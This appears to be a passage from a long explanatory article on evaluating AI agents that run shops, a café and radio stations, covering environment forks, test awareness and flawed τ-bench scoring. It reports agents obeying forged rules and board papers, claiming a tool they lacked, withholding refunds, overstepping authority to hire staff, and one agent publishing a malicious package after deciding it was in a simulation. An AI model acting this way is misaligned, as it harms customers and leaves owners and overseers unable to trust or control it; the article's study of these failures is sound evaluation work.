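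It is doubtful that the manager helped. After it arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the agents gave away half as many items, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The manager rejected more than a hundred requests for leniency towards customers and approved about eight times as many. The shop can lose more money even as discounts fall, because a refund gives up the whole price of an item and a discount only part of it. Suppose every item sells for $10, and the shop starts with 100 discounts of 20% and 10 refunds, which cost it $300 in total. If discounts fall by 80% and refunds triple, it grants 20 discounts and 30 refunds, which cost it $340. A score based only on the number of discounts would show a large improvement despite the greater loss.

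Anthropic points out that the manager ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its blind spots. On some nights, the two agents also sent each other ecstatic messages about "eternal transcendence", until Anthropic wrote firmer prompts.

Some failures persisted. A product engineer asked to agree in advance on a price for a large amount of onions in January, and both agents responded enthusiastically. Under the manager's terms, the shop or the customer would pay the other the difference between $0.65 a pound and the January price on 400 pounds. If onions had risen to $1 a pound, the shop would have owed $140. A colleague then told the agents about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 American law that bans such contracts, and the manager cancelled the deal.

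On another occasion, an employee reported thefts from the fridge. The agent asked that employee to become its security officer and offered $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It had no authority to hire anyone, and it backed down when someone pointed this out.

The third case was a vote on a name for the chief executive. One employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", after a colleague called Mihir. The agent announced that Mihir had been elected chief executive, and the people overseeing the project had to reverse the decision. In all three cases someone noticed the mistake and stepped in, so the trial doesn't show what the agents would have done if left alone.

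### Why journalists took over the testing

For months, Anthropic's employees tried to trick the agent for fun, which exposed many of its weaknesses. They then tired of pressing for discounts and moved on to other tricks, and eventually Anthropic noticed that they were trying those less often too. A real environment can therefore expose fewer failures over time even if nobody changes its design.

The agent's record also looks better when staff get bored of testing it. If staff ask for an undeserved discount 50 times a week and succeed one time in five, the shop grants ten. If they later ask only ten times a week and succeed at the same rate, it grants two, which is an 80% drop even though the agent is just as gullible. Anthropic reports how far discounts fell but not how many people asked for them, so its figures don't show how much of the fall came from the agent becoming firmer. Simulated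 customers don't get bored, but they are unlikely to think of requests as unusual as onion futures.

Anthropic gave the agent to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* to test. Joanna Stern's account of the test, which To Vima republished, covers three weeks in late 2025. The machine was a cabinet with an attached fridge and no sensors or locks. Stern stocked it and logged its contents herself.

The first version ran on Sonnet 3.7 and kept to its rules while only a handful of colleagues could write to it. The newspaper then gave nearly 70 journalists access. One of them spent more than 140 messages persuading the agent that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it declared a free-for-all that was meant to last a day. Another cited a fake company rule and ordered it to stop charging, and the agent cut every price to zero. It also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, a live fish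 and some wine, and gave them all away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red.

It is unclear how much of this the agent did alone. Futurism's *Anthropic's Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt*, excerpted by Briefly, reports that a human approved the agent's orders at first and that it could later spend up to $80 by itself. A PlayStation 5 costs several times that, so if the limit still applied, a person must have approved the order.

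After a week, Anthropic switched to the phase-two version, with Sonnet 4.5 and the Seymour Cash manager. This version refused special requests for a while. Then the journalist behind the Soviet story produced a forged company charter and forged board minutes. According to these papers, the board had suspended the manager's powers and all profit-making sales. The manager accepted them, and everything was free again.

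Machines with much the same design had been making steady profits in Anthropic's offices since October. Those profits depended on customers who had mostly stopped attacking the agent, and an owner can't assume that other customers will do the same. The bankruptcy at the newspaper is also limited evidence. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the agent had lost track of its goals as its context window filled up. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's adversarial testing team, also told Stern that this model had fewer guardrails than the one Anthropic provides to Claude's users.

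### A store in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm

Andon Labs then gave agents larger businesses to run. Its founders signed a three-year lease for a San Francisco store, Andon Market, and gave an agent called Luna a corporate credit card, according to Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*. The store opened on 10 April 2026. Shop Association's *AI Store Manager Makes Some Odd Choices* reports that Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and that the store had no window displays and too many toilet seat covers. Luna chooses the goods, sets the prices and hires the staff, who greet customers and fill the shelves.

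The agent's degree of independence is hard to establish. *On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market post in the agent's voice, claims that the agent makes dozens of decisions a day, most without human input, and consults "the Board" when stuck. An agent's own account is weak evidence. In one of Andon Labs' office deployments, an agent running on GPT-5 described in detail a tool for filling Amazon shopping carts that it didn't have, and it kept claiming to have it through several rounds of questions. A log of every human intervention would show how much the shop's agent does on its own.

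The Stockholm café opened in mid-April 2026, managed by an agent called Mona, which initially used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Human baristas make the coffee. Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes Andon Labs' description of the first weeks. The agent ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, but the staff warned that they would probably explode. To avoid spoilage, it bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. It applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit with its own sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police sent the application back. PC Gamer reports that on some days the agent failed to order bread, so the café had no sandwiches.

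One barista said that his pay was good but that the agent messaged him at all hours of the night, forgot his holiday requests and regularly asked him to pay for purchases himself, according to Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*. Andon Labs said that it would have intervened if the agent had set the pay too low. The trial can therefore show what wage an agent chooses, but not what happens to a business that underpays its staff.

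### Two errors of inference at the café

In a 2026 talk, Petersson said that the café had lost 6,000 in a few months under Gemini (he didn't name the currency). Andon Labs replaced the model with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, partly because Gemini had agreed to a customer's request for a 99% discount. The results looked better about a month later, but the profit curve isn't evidence that GPT-5.5 is the better café manager.

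Demand changed along with the model. Gemini ran the café while newspapers were writing about it and 50 to 80 curious customers came in each day. GPT-5.5 took over after the launch publicity had passed, and it probably inherited suppliers, trained staff and some of the 6,000 napkins the agent had bought earlier. Publicity would have raised Gemini's sales, while set-up costs and unpredictable demand would have reduced its profit, so the comparison could be biased in favor of either model. Petersson warned that the setting was too messy for a clear comparison. The chart also leaves out fixed costs, so a rising curve doesn't mean the café is profitable.

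A similar café that kept its old model would help separate the effect of the switch from the trend in demand. If the weekly result improved by $500 at the café that switched and by $300 at the other over the same weeks, the estimated effect of the switch would be $200. With a single café, Andon Labs could instead choose at random which of the two models runs it each week. This would also separate the models' effects from the trend, but one model's leftover stock and annoyed customers would carry over into the other's week.

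Andon Labs asked its café agent, GPT-5.5, to justify the café's opening hours. The agent analysed past sales and concluded that the current hours were the best ones because there were no sales outside them. But the café had never been open outside those hours, so it would have had no sales then whether demand was high or low. The lack of sales was therefore not evidence of low demand. To measure demand at 7 a.m., for example, the agent would have to open early on some mornings and count the customers.

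### What the vending simulation could have produced

Vending-Bench can reproduce many errors in pricing, ordering and record-keeping. It is less able to reproduce failures that start with a customer's idea or involve staff, laws or a kitchen.

| Failure in a real shop | Could Vending-Bench have produced it? |
|---|---|
| Selling below cost | Yes. The agent sets the prices, and simulated customers buy more when prices are low |
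| Buying far too much stock | Yes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet filled its storeroom in the first version |
| Forgetting to order bread | Yes, in the form of an empty machine |
| Claiming to be human | Possibly. Agents in the simulation also lost touch with their situation, but no customer questioned them about it |
| Giving in to customers | Only in part. Customers in the second version demand refunds, but 70 people don't plot together against the agent |
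| Inventing an account for customers' payments | No. Customers pay at the machine |
| The onion contract | No. Customers don't propose contracts, although agents in the Arena make illegal price agreements with each other |
| Offering an illegal wage | No. A program does the physical work, and the agent has nobody to hire |
| Accepting a false election or forged board papers | No. The business has no board and no colleagues |
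| Ordering eggs without a stove | No. A vending machine has no kitchen |
| Misreading sales outside opening hours | Not in this form. An agent could make a similar mistake about a product it had never stocked |

The second version of the simulation also includes suppliers that cheat or go out of business, whereas in phase one Andon Labs supplied all the goods. Its developers could now add an onion trader, but they would probably not have thought of one before a real customer did.

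### One deployment is one observation

A failure in a real shop proves that such a failure can happen but gives very little evidence of how often it does. For example, the month in which the agent claimed to be human can be treated as a single run. At 95% confidence, that run rules out only monthly probabilities of such an episode below 5%. If the episode had not occurred, the run would have ruled out only probabilities above 95%.

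Even the 5% floor is too high, because nobody had specified this failure in advance. Suppose an agent can fail in 100 bizarre ways, each independently with a 1% chance per month. The chance of at least one such failure in a given month is 63%, so Anthropic would probably have had something strange to report even though each kind of failure was rare.

Counting conversations instead of months gives a larger sample, but the conversations aren't independent, because the agent carries its notes from one to the next and customers copy each other's successful tricks. Calculating how often customers fool the agent also requires the total number of attempts. Andon Labs says that each of its seven office machines saw several attempts on most days. An average of only two a day per machine would make 420 attempts in a 30-day month. The company published striking examples but not the number of attempts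 or the share that succeeded. It also concedes that customers' eagerness to trick the agent makes the test less realistic, so even a complete count would come from unusually hostile customers.

More shops would give more independent observations, but each needs premises, stock and months of trading, and no two would have the same customers. Petersson's alternative is to copy a real business at a chosen moment and run the copy forward from there many times in simulation.

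## Copying a real business into a repeatable test

Andon Labs has also given four AI models a radio station each to run. Barrett Media (2026) reports that each agent began with $20 and instructions to build a radio personality and make a profit, and that it controlled its own music, programming, finances and contact with listeners. On 6 June 2026, the agent at Gemini's station apologised on air for having played "Erika", a Nazi-era German army marching song that the far right still uses. One listener had requested it, and others later explained its history. In its apology, the agent said the song had slipped through as folk music.

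One request provides very little evidence of how often the agent would play such a song, or whether another model would have refused. Andon Labs can't run thousands of similar stations and wait for the same request, so it copied the station, as Petersson described in his 2026 talk.

### How an environment fork works

An environment fork is a copy of a real deployment, with its history, that continues in simulation from a chosen moment. The tester first saves what the agent has accumulated in the real business, such as its messages and notes, then copies the environment, which for a radio station would include the music library and the bank balance. In the simulation, software stands in for the listeners. The tester can restart the same copy as often as needed, with the same model or a different one.

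Andon Labs replayed the song request 25 times with each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song in over 90% of its trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 refused every time. In some trials, Gemini played the song after writing in its reasoning that it had historical baggage and called for great care, so ignorance can't explain those trials, despite what the agent said in its apology.

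Twenty-five trials leave a lot of uncertainty. If Grok played the song 23 times and Gemini 13 times, the 95% intervals for their true rates run from about 74% to 99% and from about 31% to 72%. For Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which each had 25 clean runs, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is 11.3%. At a true rate of 11%, a station that received this request every week would play the song about six times a year. The replay clearly separates Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 from Grok and Gemini, but it can't show whether Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 is safer.

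### One moment, many moments

Every trial starts from the same request at the same moment, so the 11.3% bound applies only to that moment. A model might refuse "Erika" every time and still play a less famous song with the same history. To estimate how often an agent fails over a year of broadcasting, the tester must fork the station at many moments.

Let pᵢ be the probability that the agent fails when it continues from moment i. If the tester picks k moments at random and runs m continuations from each, the variance of the estimated average failure rate is

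B/k + W/(km),

where B is the variance of pᵢ between moments and W is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), the variation between continuations of the same moment. Extra continuations shrink only the second term. Suppose the agent fails half the time at one moment in ten and never at the others, so that its average failure rate is 5%. Then B is 0.0225 and W is 0.025. Ten moments with 25 continuations each give a standard error of 4.8 percentage points. The same 250 runs spread over 250 moments give 1.4 points. Repeating a single moment is the better choice when the tester already knows about a failure and wants to learn which other models share it.

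The other models in the replay also apparently inherited the history of a station that Gemini had run. According to Android Authority's *Gemini, Claude, and ChatGPT were asked to run a radio station* (2026), the four stations started from identical instructions but developed very different personalities. A station that Opus 4.8 had run from the start might therefore have attracted different listeners and requests. The replay more closely resembles replacing one model with another in a running business, as Andon Labs did at its café.

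### What stays real after the fork

When the test forks from the real business, the agent's situation is real, including the unpaid bills and its own muddled notes, whereas a purely simulated shop usually starts with tidy books. After the fork, the simulator generates the listeners' replies, the sales, the new emails and the results of the agent's actions. The agent's records still contain its real history, but each simulated day adds invented events to them.

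Petersson said that an agent can't possibly know during the first few turns that it is in a simulation. This is nearly true of the first message, because the agent can receive exactly what it would have received in the real business. Later messages give it more evidence. If each simulated reply had a 1% chance of revealing the simulation, independently of the others, the agent would remain unsuspecting in 90% of runs after ten replies, 37% after a hundred, and less than 1% after five hundred. A fork therefore suits a single decision, such as whether to play a song or pay a refund, better than a year of trading. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* (2026), a summary of the talk, also questions whether a few realistic turns are enough to test long-term behaviour. A tester could partly avoid this problem by making a new fork of the real business every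 week and keeping each continuation short.

OpenAI uses forks that last only one reply, and has compared the predictions from them with what happened after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a newer model write the next reply. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments of GPT-5 models. Automated graders counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the simulated replies, and later in real ones.

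OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that half of its predicted misbehaviour rates were within a factor of 1.5 of the real rates. For GPT-5.4, the method did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as under the previous model, but it beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

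The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. To find the source of such errors, they also ran GPT-5.4 in the simulator on conversations from its own deployment. The model and the kind of conversation were the same as in real use, so any difference in the results had to come from the simulated environment. The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. Without it, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, caused by using the older model's conversations.

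This is mildly reassuring about inherited histories, although a ChatGPT conversation is much shorter than months of running a radio station. The accuracy figures also cover only a single reply. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful gain from simulating more turns, but a shop agent acts on the consequences of its earlier decisions, which chat replies hardly test.

Agents that use tools are harder to fork, because the simulator must make up responses from websites, banks and other programs. The copy can't be connected to the real ones, because the agent could then do the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues tried a solution on about 120,000 records of coding agents working inside OpenAI. One model simulated the tools, and another was shown a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. At first it picked the simulated one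 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing, once the simulator could consult the original record, a copy of the code from that date, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only network services. The simulator for a forked shop could similarly consult the shop's real email log, its accounts and its suppliers' past replies.

### Recognising a test and acting on it

Simulation awareness is an agent's belief that it is in a test or simulation. Petersson claimed that forking reduces it dramatically, but he supported this only with an on-stage demonstration. He forked the San Francisco store and asked the copied agent whether it thought it was in a simulation. It replied that it was running a very real store. In his experience, models that suspect a simulation answer "absolutely". But this single answer means little unless we know how the agent in the real store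 would answer the same question.

Williams and colleagues compared real and simulated records by showing GPT-5.2 complete records and asking whether each came from real use or from a test. It classified 5.4% of real conversations as tests, 5.1% of simulated ones, and between 98.9% and 100% of conventional tests. It relied mostly on format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py. Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

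A model that can recognise a test when asked doesn't necessarily mention it unprompted. In tests designed to provoke misconduct, GPT-5.2's reasoning included a statement that it was in such a test in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, depending on the group of tests. In real conversations, the figure was 0.018%. In *AI pulls back the curtain*, Nadeau calls such a remark "simulation observation" to avoid making claims about deeper awareness. The remark doesn't show that the agent acted differently. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes an agent that worked out that it was in a sealed-off test from the nature of its task and its knowledge of the institute's work. AISI warns that such an agent may no longer behave as it would in deployment, which is a reason to check its behaviour before concluding that it changed.

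Claude Fable 5 came closer to acting on the belief that it was in a simulation. When a customer in Vending-Bench wanted a refund for a defective item, the agent reasoned that it "could reasonably skip" the payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". The belief may still not be the cause, because Fable 5 might have found another excuse without it. Claude Opus 4.6 had considered withholding a $3.50 refund that it had already promised. In the reasoning that Petersson showed, it didn't mention a simulation, but argued that every dollar counts and that the customer would probably give up.

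### How much recognition changes behaviour

An agent that recognises a test could distort the result in either direction. It may behave better because it expects somebody to check its work, so a clean record would overstate its safety. It may also behave worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt, as in Fable 5's reasoning, so the test would overstate the danger. A tester who knows only that the agent recognised the test can't tell which way to correct the result.

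Anthropic has published evidence that awareness of a test affects a model's behaviour, in a system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model. Petersson showed a chart from it that plots misaligned behaviour against how openly four Claude models voiced awareness of a test. He said that more aware models behave differently, but not by how much. One label on the chart is "unsteered", which suggests that Anthropic also altered the models' internal activity to make them more or less aware. That would be better evidence that awareness changes behaviour than a comparison of runs in which a model did or didn't mention a test, because a dramatic scenario can both look staged and tempt an agent to misbehave.

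Williams and colleagues also used a model to judge whether such thoughts influenced GPT-5.2's decisions. They found an influence more often in the tests designed to provoke misconduct than in simulated conversations. This too is evidence of an effect, but only if GPT-5.2's written reasoning accurately reflects why it acted.

The clearest case is an incident that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. An agent reasoned that publishing a malicious software package on the real internet would be wrong. It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, which apparently removed the objection, and published the package on the real internet.

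### Is misconduct in a simulation only play?

Some people argue that an agent that misbehaves in what it knows is a simulation is playing a game, and that this is no worse than bankrupting friends at Monopoly. Even Petersson called Fable 5's reasoning "fair enough", and he said in his talk that models know when they are in a simulation. Opponents reply that agents would also have to recognise when customers are real, and that nobody has shown that they do so reliably.

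Defenders of the comparison would have to show that the agent believed it was in a simulation before it decided to misbehave, that it behaves well in the same situation when it believes the customer is real, and that it almost never mistakes real customers for simulated ones. Their opponents would need evidence that agents make this mistake often enough to matter and misbehave as a result, or that the misconduct continues in forks that the agent can't distinguish from real business.

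GPT-5.2's results support both sides. It recognised nearly every conventional test, which fits Petersson's remark that models know when they are in a simulation. But it also classified 5.4% of real conversations as tests, and real conversations are far more common. If one conversation in a thousand were a test, the model would flag that test and about 54 real conversations. An agent that cheated whenever it thought it was in a test would be cheating real people in 54 of those 55 cases. The true number of real people cheated is probably lower, because GPT-5.2 gave these answers only when asked and seldom raises the question itself. Still, an owner can't rely on an agent's good behaviour if it depends on the agent guessing correctly whether it is in a test. The comparison with games is a good reason not to apply Vending-Bench's rates of misconduct to a real shop, but it doesn't make the misconduct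 harmless.

Andon Labs could use forks to help measure the effect. It could fork a real shop at the moment when a customer asks for a refund, then tell the agent in half of the copies that the customer is simulated. If the agent withholds the refund in 20% of the copies where it is told this and in 10% of the others, Andon Labs would need about 200 copies of each kind, far more than 25, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

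A refund request is an ordinary event, so the unchanged copies would probably seem real. More dramatic situations are harder to test this way. Anthropic gave an automated tester, which invents situations for an agent, access to real instructions, tools and code. In scenarios that tempted the agent to cheat on its task, this raised the share of simulated records that a judge mistook for real ones from 4.6% to 32.8%. But when the scenario was implausible or the stakes were very high, the request became the main reason the record looked artificial. For example, a supplier's sudden offer of a million dollars to poison the drinks would seem fake even in a perfect copy of the shop.

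## Simulated customers and faulty scoring: the τ-bench service tests

An environment fork needs a real business to copy. A company that hasn't yet let its agent talk to customers has to invent them, usually by having a language model play each one. In 2024, the customer-service company Sierra released τ-bench, a widely used test of this kind. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) describes 165 tasks, 115 in an online shop and 50 at an airline. Sierra's 2025 successor, τ²-bench, adds a phone company.

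### One airline request

The agent plays the service representative. It has a written company policy and tools for reading and changing a database. The airline database holds 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The model that plays the customer follows an instruction that the agent never sees.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of such an instruction. The customer, Sophia Silva, wants to fly from Chicago to Philadelphia on 26 May, on the same flight she booked for 10 May, but she doesn't know its number. She also wants to bring a second passenger, Kevin Smith. She will spend up to $500 and pay only with one of her travel certificates. If the price is higher, she will book for herself alone.

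The agent asks for her user ID, opens her profile, finds the earlier reservation and reads the flight number from it. It then looks up that flight on 26 May. If an economy seat costs $270, two cost $540, so the simulated customer should drop Kevin once the agent quotes the price. Under the policy, the agent must ask about travel insurance and can accept only one certificate per reservation. It must also list the details and get a "yes" before it books.

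When the conversation ends, the scorer compares the database with the expected one, which here contains one new reservation for Sophia alone. An agent that booked both seats would fail. If the customer asked for information, the scorer also searches the agent's messages for the required text, such as a refund of "54.04", and the agent must pass both checks.

This scorer is fast and needs no human judge, but it works only if each task has exactly one correct ending. Yao and colleagues therefore ran the tasks repeatedly with GPT-4 Turbo and rewrote the instructions until they found no more ambiguities. They concede that an agent can still pass after breaching policy, for example by returning an item without asking the customer to confirm.

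In the phone company's tasks, the customer has tools too. One customer has no signal because the phone is in airplane mode and its SIM card is loose. The agent can't touch the phone, so it has to talk the customer through both fixes, and the scorer checks whether the phone has service at the end. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 succeeded in 34% of these tasks. Its success rate was 18 percentage points higher when it received a summary of the problem and could operate the phone itself, so dealing with the customer accounted for much of the difficulty.

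### Eight successes in a row

Yao and colleagues also measured consistency. They defined pass^k as the chance that k separate attempts at the same task all succeed, averaged over the tasks. Suppose an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times. There are C(n,k) ways to choose k of those attempts, and C(c,k) of these choices contain only successes. The estimate for the task is therefore

C(c,k) / C(n,k).

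With six successes in eight attempts, the estimate of pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%. Squaring the 75% success rate gives 56%. Squaring produces estimates that are too high on average, because good luck raises the squared rate more than equally bad luck lowers it.

If an agent succeeds in 90% of attempts at every task and the attempts are independent, pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. This is the lowest possible value for an agent with a 90% average. An agent that always succeeds at nine tasks in ten and always fails at the tenth has the same average, but its pass^8 is 90%.

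In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of attempts at the retail tasks, but its pass^8, the average chance of succeeding at a task eight times out of eight, was just under 25%. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so its failures were partly concentrated in certain tasks. It could have been fully reliable on at most a quarter of the tasks.

The average shows an owner how many customers the agent will fail. But to decide which requests the agent may handle alone, the owner needs to know whether it gets the same request right every time. If all the failures involve group bookings, human staff can take those over, but dividing the work this way won't help if every kind of request fails one time in ten.

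An inconsistent agent also lets customers get things they aren't entitled to by asking repeatedly. If the agent correctly refuses a refund in 90% of conversations, a customer who tries eight times has a 57% chance of getting it. Programmers often use a more forgiving measure, pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits code because a programmer can test several versions and keep one that works, whereas a service agent usually gets one chance with each customer.

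### Passing without doing anything

GPT-4o had the best airline score in 2024, with 35%. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first with 56% and Claude Opus 4.1 second with 54%, a difference of one task out of 50. GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting scored 30%. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues used real people as the customers and measured 63.6% for GPT-5.2 across the airline and retail tasks. All of these models have successors, which may do much better.

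The airline scores look less impressive given that Zhu and colleagues' silent program passed 38% of the airline tasks, though only 6% of the retail ones. In one airline task, a customer asks to cancel a flight and get a refund, which the agent should refuse if the ticket is non-refundable. The scorer requires no particular text for this task, so a program that says nothing passes. A second program, which printed all the data, passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail ones, because the required text was sometimes as short as "4".

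The silent program would therefore have outscored GPT-4o in 2024. The program passed 19 tasks (38%), four more than GPT-5's 15 (30%). If the scorer was the same, GPT-5 failed at least four tasks it could have passed by doing nothing, probably because it changed reservations it should have left alone.

High scores are hard to interpret too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56% means it passed 28 of the 50 tasks. If these included all 19 that the silent program passes, it passed only 9 of the other 31, or 29%. Repeated attempts don't reveal the problem, because the silent program behaves the same way every time and its pass^8 is also 38%.

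### Failing by a permitted route

Anthropic described the opposite error when it released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. A customer with a basic economy ticket wanted a different flight. Under the airline's policy, the agent can't change flights on a basic economy reservation, but it can change them in other cabins. It can also move any reservation to another cabin if the customer pays the difference. Opus 4.5 worked out that it could upgrade the ticket and then change the flight. The test counted only a refusal as correct, so it marked this as a failure.

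Whether the scorer was wrong depends on how strictly one reads the policy. The policy allows each step, and the airline receives the higher fare that normally includes the right to change flights, so upgrading a ticket and then changing the flight looks legitimate. Moving the customer back to basic economy afterwards is harder to defend, because the customer then has a changed basic economy ticket, which the rule was evidently meant to prevent. A real airline with the same policy would have had the same gap in its rules. When Anthropic stated in the policy that the intent was to rule out every path to a change, the model stopped using this route.

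The case also shows a weakness in how Yao and colleagues checked that each task had only one correct ending. They relied on runs by GPT-4 Turbo, which couldn't reveal a second ending if the model never tried the upgrade. A scorer may therefore work well for weak agents but mark down stronger ones, and a developer could mistake the lower scores for a decline in ability.

The phone company's scorer is less prone to this error because it accepts any steps that restore service. However, it checks only the conditions its designers wrote down. If none of them covers the customer's contract, an agent could repair the phone, switch the customer to a more expensive plan and still pass.

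### Simulated customers compared with people

A simulated customer can make a task impossible or too easy. Annotators read 100 airline conversations for Barres and colleagues and found mistakes by the simulated customer in 47. In 13 of these, the mistake prevented the agent from completing the task, so even a perfect agent would score only about 87%. In the phone company's tasks, 8 of 50 conversations contained a mistake and 3 contained a critical one. Barres and colleagues attribute the lower error rate to the simulated phone, which limits what the customer can do and report.

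Zhou and colleagues tested whether simulated customers make the task too easy. They gave the τ-bench instructions to 451 people, who played the customers with GPT-5.2 as the agent, and then had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent scored 63.6% with people. It scored higher with most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8% with one, though luck may have raised that figure a little because it is the highest of 31. The agent scored lower with four models trained to imitate users or human behaviour than it did with people, but Zhou and colleagues think this was because those models couldn't follow the instructions.

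The table compares the messages of real customers with those of GPT-4o in the same role.

| Share of customer messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain a polite phrase | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Propose a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

An agent tested only with GPT-4o as the simulated customer rarely encounters curt or impatient customers. In one retail task, a person who wanted to return an air purifier answered the agent's request for details with only "Daiki Johnson 80273" and needed eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave the details in full sentences, volunteered that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns. When the agent opened the wrong reservation in an airline task, the person replied "Wrong reservation" twice, while GPT-4o apologised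 and asked for help.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, tested a GPT-4o agent on 18 retail tasks with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They sorted the tasks into six levels of difficulty by how often the agent succeeded with a simulated customer, from never to always in five runs. If hᵢ is the success rate with people at level i, sᵢ the rate with simulated customers, and wᵢ the share of human attempts at that level, their calibration error is

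Σ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|.

This measure is useful because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an overall average. The agent succeeded in 45.2% of attempts with American participants, about 5 points below its average with simulated customers, which is 50% over the six levels by design. The calibration error was much larger, at 15.1 points. At the hardest level, where the agent had never succeeded with a simulated customer, it succeeded with 30.8% of people. At the level where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded with only 39.0% of people.

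Part of this error comes from the sorting and would appear even with perfect simulated customers. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task has about a one in three chance of failing it five times in a row. If that happens, the task is put in the hardest group because of bad luck, and the agent will probably do better on it next time with any customer, simulated or human.

The agent served some groups much worse than others. It succeeded in 50.6% of attempts by speakers of Standard American English (SAE) and 39.4% by speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though only 22 AAVE speakers were in that age group. The difference between dialects remained after Seshadri and colleagues adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. But they recruited White SAE speakers and Black AAVE speakers, so they can't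 fully separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups. Simulated customers also matched AAVE speakers less closely, with a calibration error of 20.3 points, compared with 11.7 for SAE speakers. The differences between countries were not statistically significant.

An agent's score can also depend on which model plays the customer. When Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent but replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.5 as the customer, the agent's score on all 115 retail tasks rose from 67.0% to 75.9%. A developer comparing two agents should therefore test both with the same simulated customer, and ideally with several.

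Making a simulated customer more realistic through instructions alone is difficult. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% among people. But the share of uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% among people, and the calibration error grew from 18 to 29 points.

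The people in both studies were playing a role and had no money of their own at stake, so they had less reason than real customers to lose patience and almost none to lie. The results therefore don't show how an agent would handle dishonest customers or the hostile sellers in a simulated market.

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated customers for a broad comparison of agents, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people. If the agents rank in the same order both times, the developer has more reason to trust the simulated ranking. The success rates should come from the tests with people.

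### Checking the scorer

If the silent program, or the one that prints everything, can pass a task, the designer should make the passing condition stricter. When the right answer is a refusal, the designer can require the agent to give the correct reason. The designer can also write a second version of the task in which the ticket is refundable, and count a success only if the agent handles both versions correctly. The silent program would then fail because it never pays the refund.

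A designer can learn more from a known correct solution by running the scorer after every step, not only at the end. Barres and colleagues do this automatically for the phone tasks, confirming that the problem remains until the last repair and is then solved. A scorer that reports success too early will pass unfinished work, and one that still reports failure after the last step will reject correct work.

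To find endings that nobody foresaw, the designer can run the strongest available agent many times and have someone who knows the policy read every failure. If the agent found a legitimate route, the designer can either accept the new ending or clarify the policy. After accepting an ending, the designer should rescore earlier agents' runs so that it counts for them too. Clarifying the policy changes the task, so those agents have to repeat it.

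Disagreements between customers and the scorer can help the designer choose which runs to read. The people in Zhou and colleagues' study judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the runs scored as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of the runs scored as passes. Customers' opinions can't replace the scorer, because a customer who gets a forbidden refund will be satisfied.

The designer should sample passes and failures separately. Suppose the scorer reports 70% success, and a careful reviewer finds that 10% of the passes and 20% of the failures are wrong. The corrected success rate is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 69%. The rate falls by only one percentage point, but 13% of the runs had the wrong label, and a developer who used those labels to decide what to fix would spend time on the wrong problems.

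Even when the scoring is correct, an agent can pass because it was given the answers beforehand. Princeton's leaderboard page *TAU-bench Airline* records that its maintainers removed one agent's results in December 2025 because the agent's file of worked examples contained tasks from the test.

When a designer finds such a leak, it is better to close it and repeat the task than to mark the run as a failure. Anthropic did this for some results of Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of web research. An improved check flagged 11 problems that a team of agents had solved in unintended ways. After Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems, the agents still solved 8.

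## A simulated market of buying and selling agents

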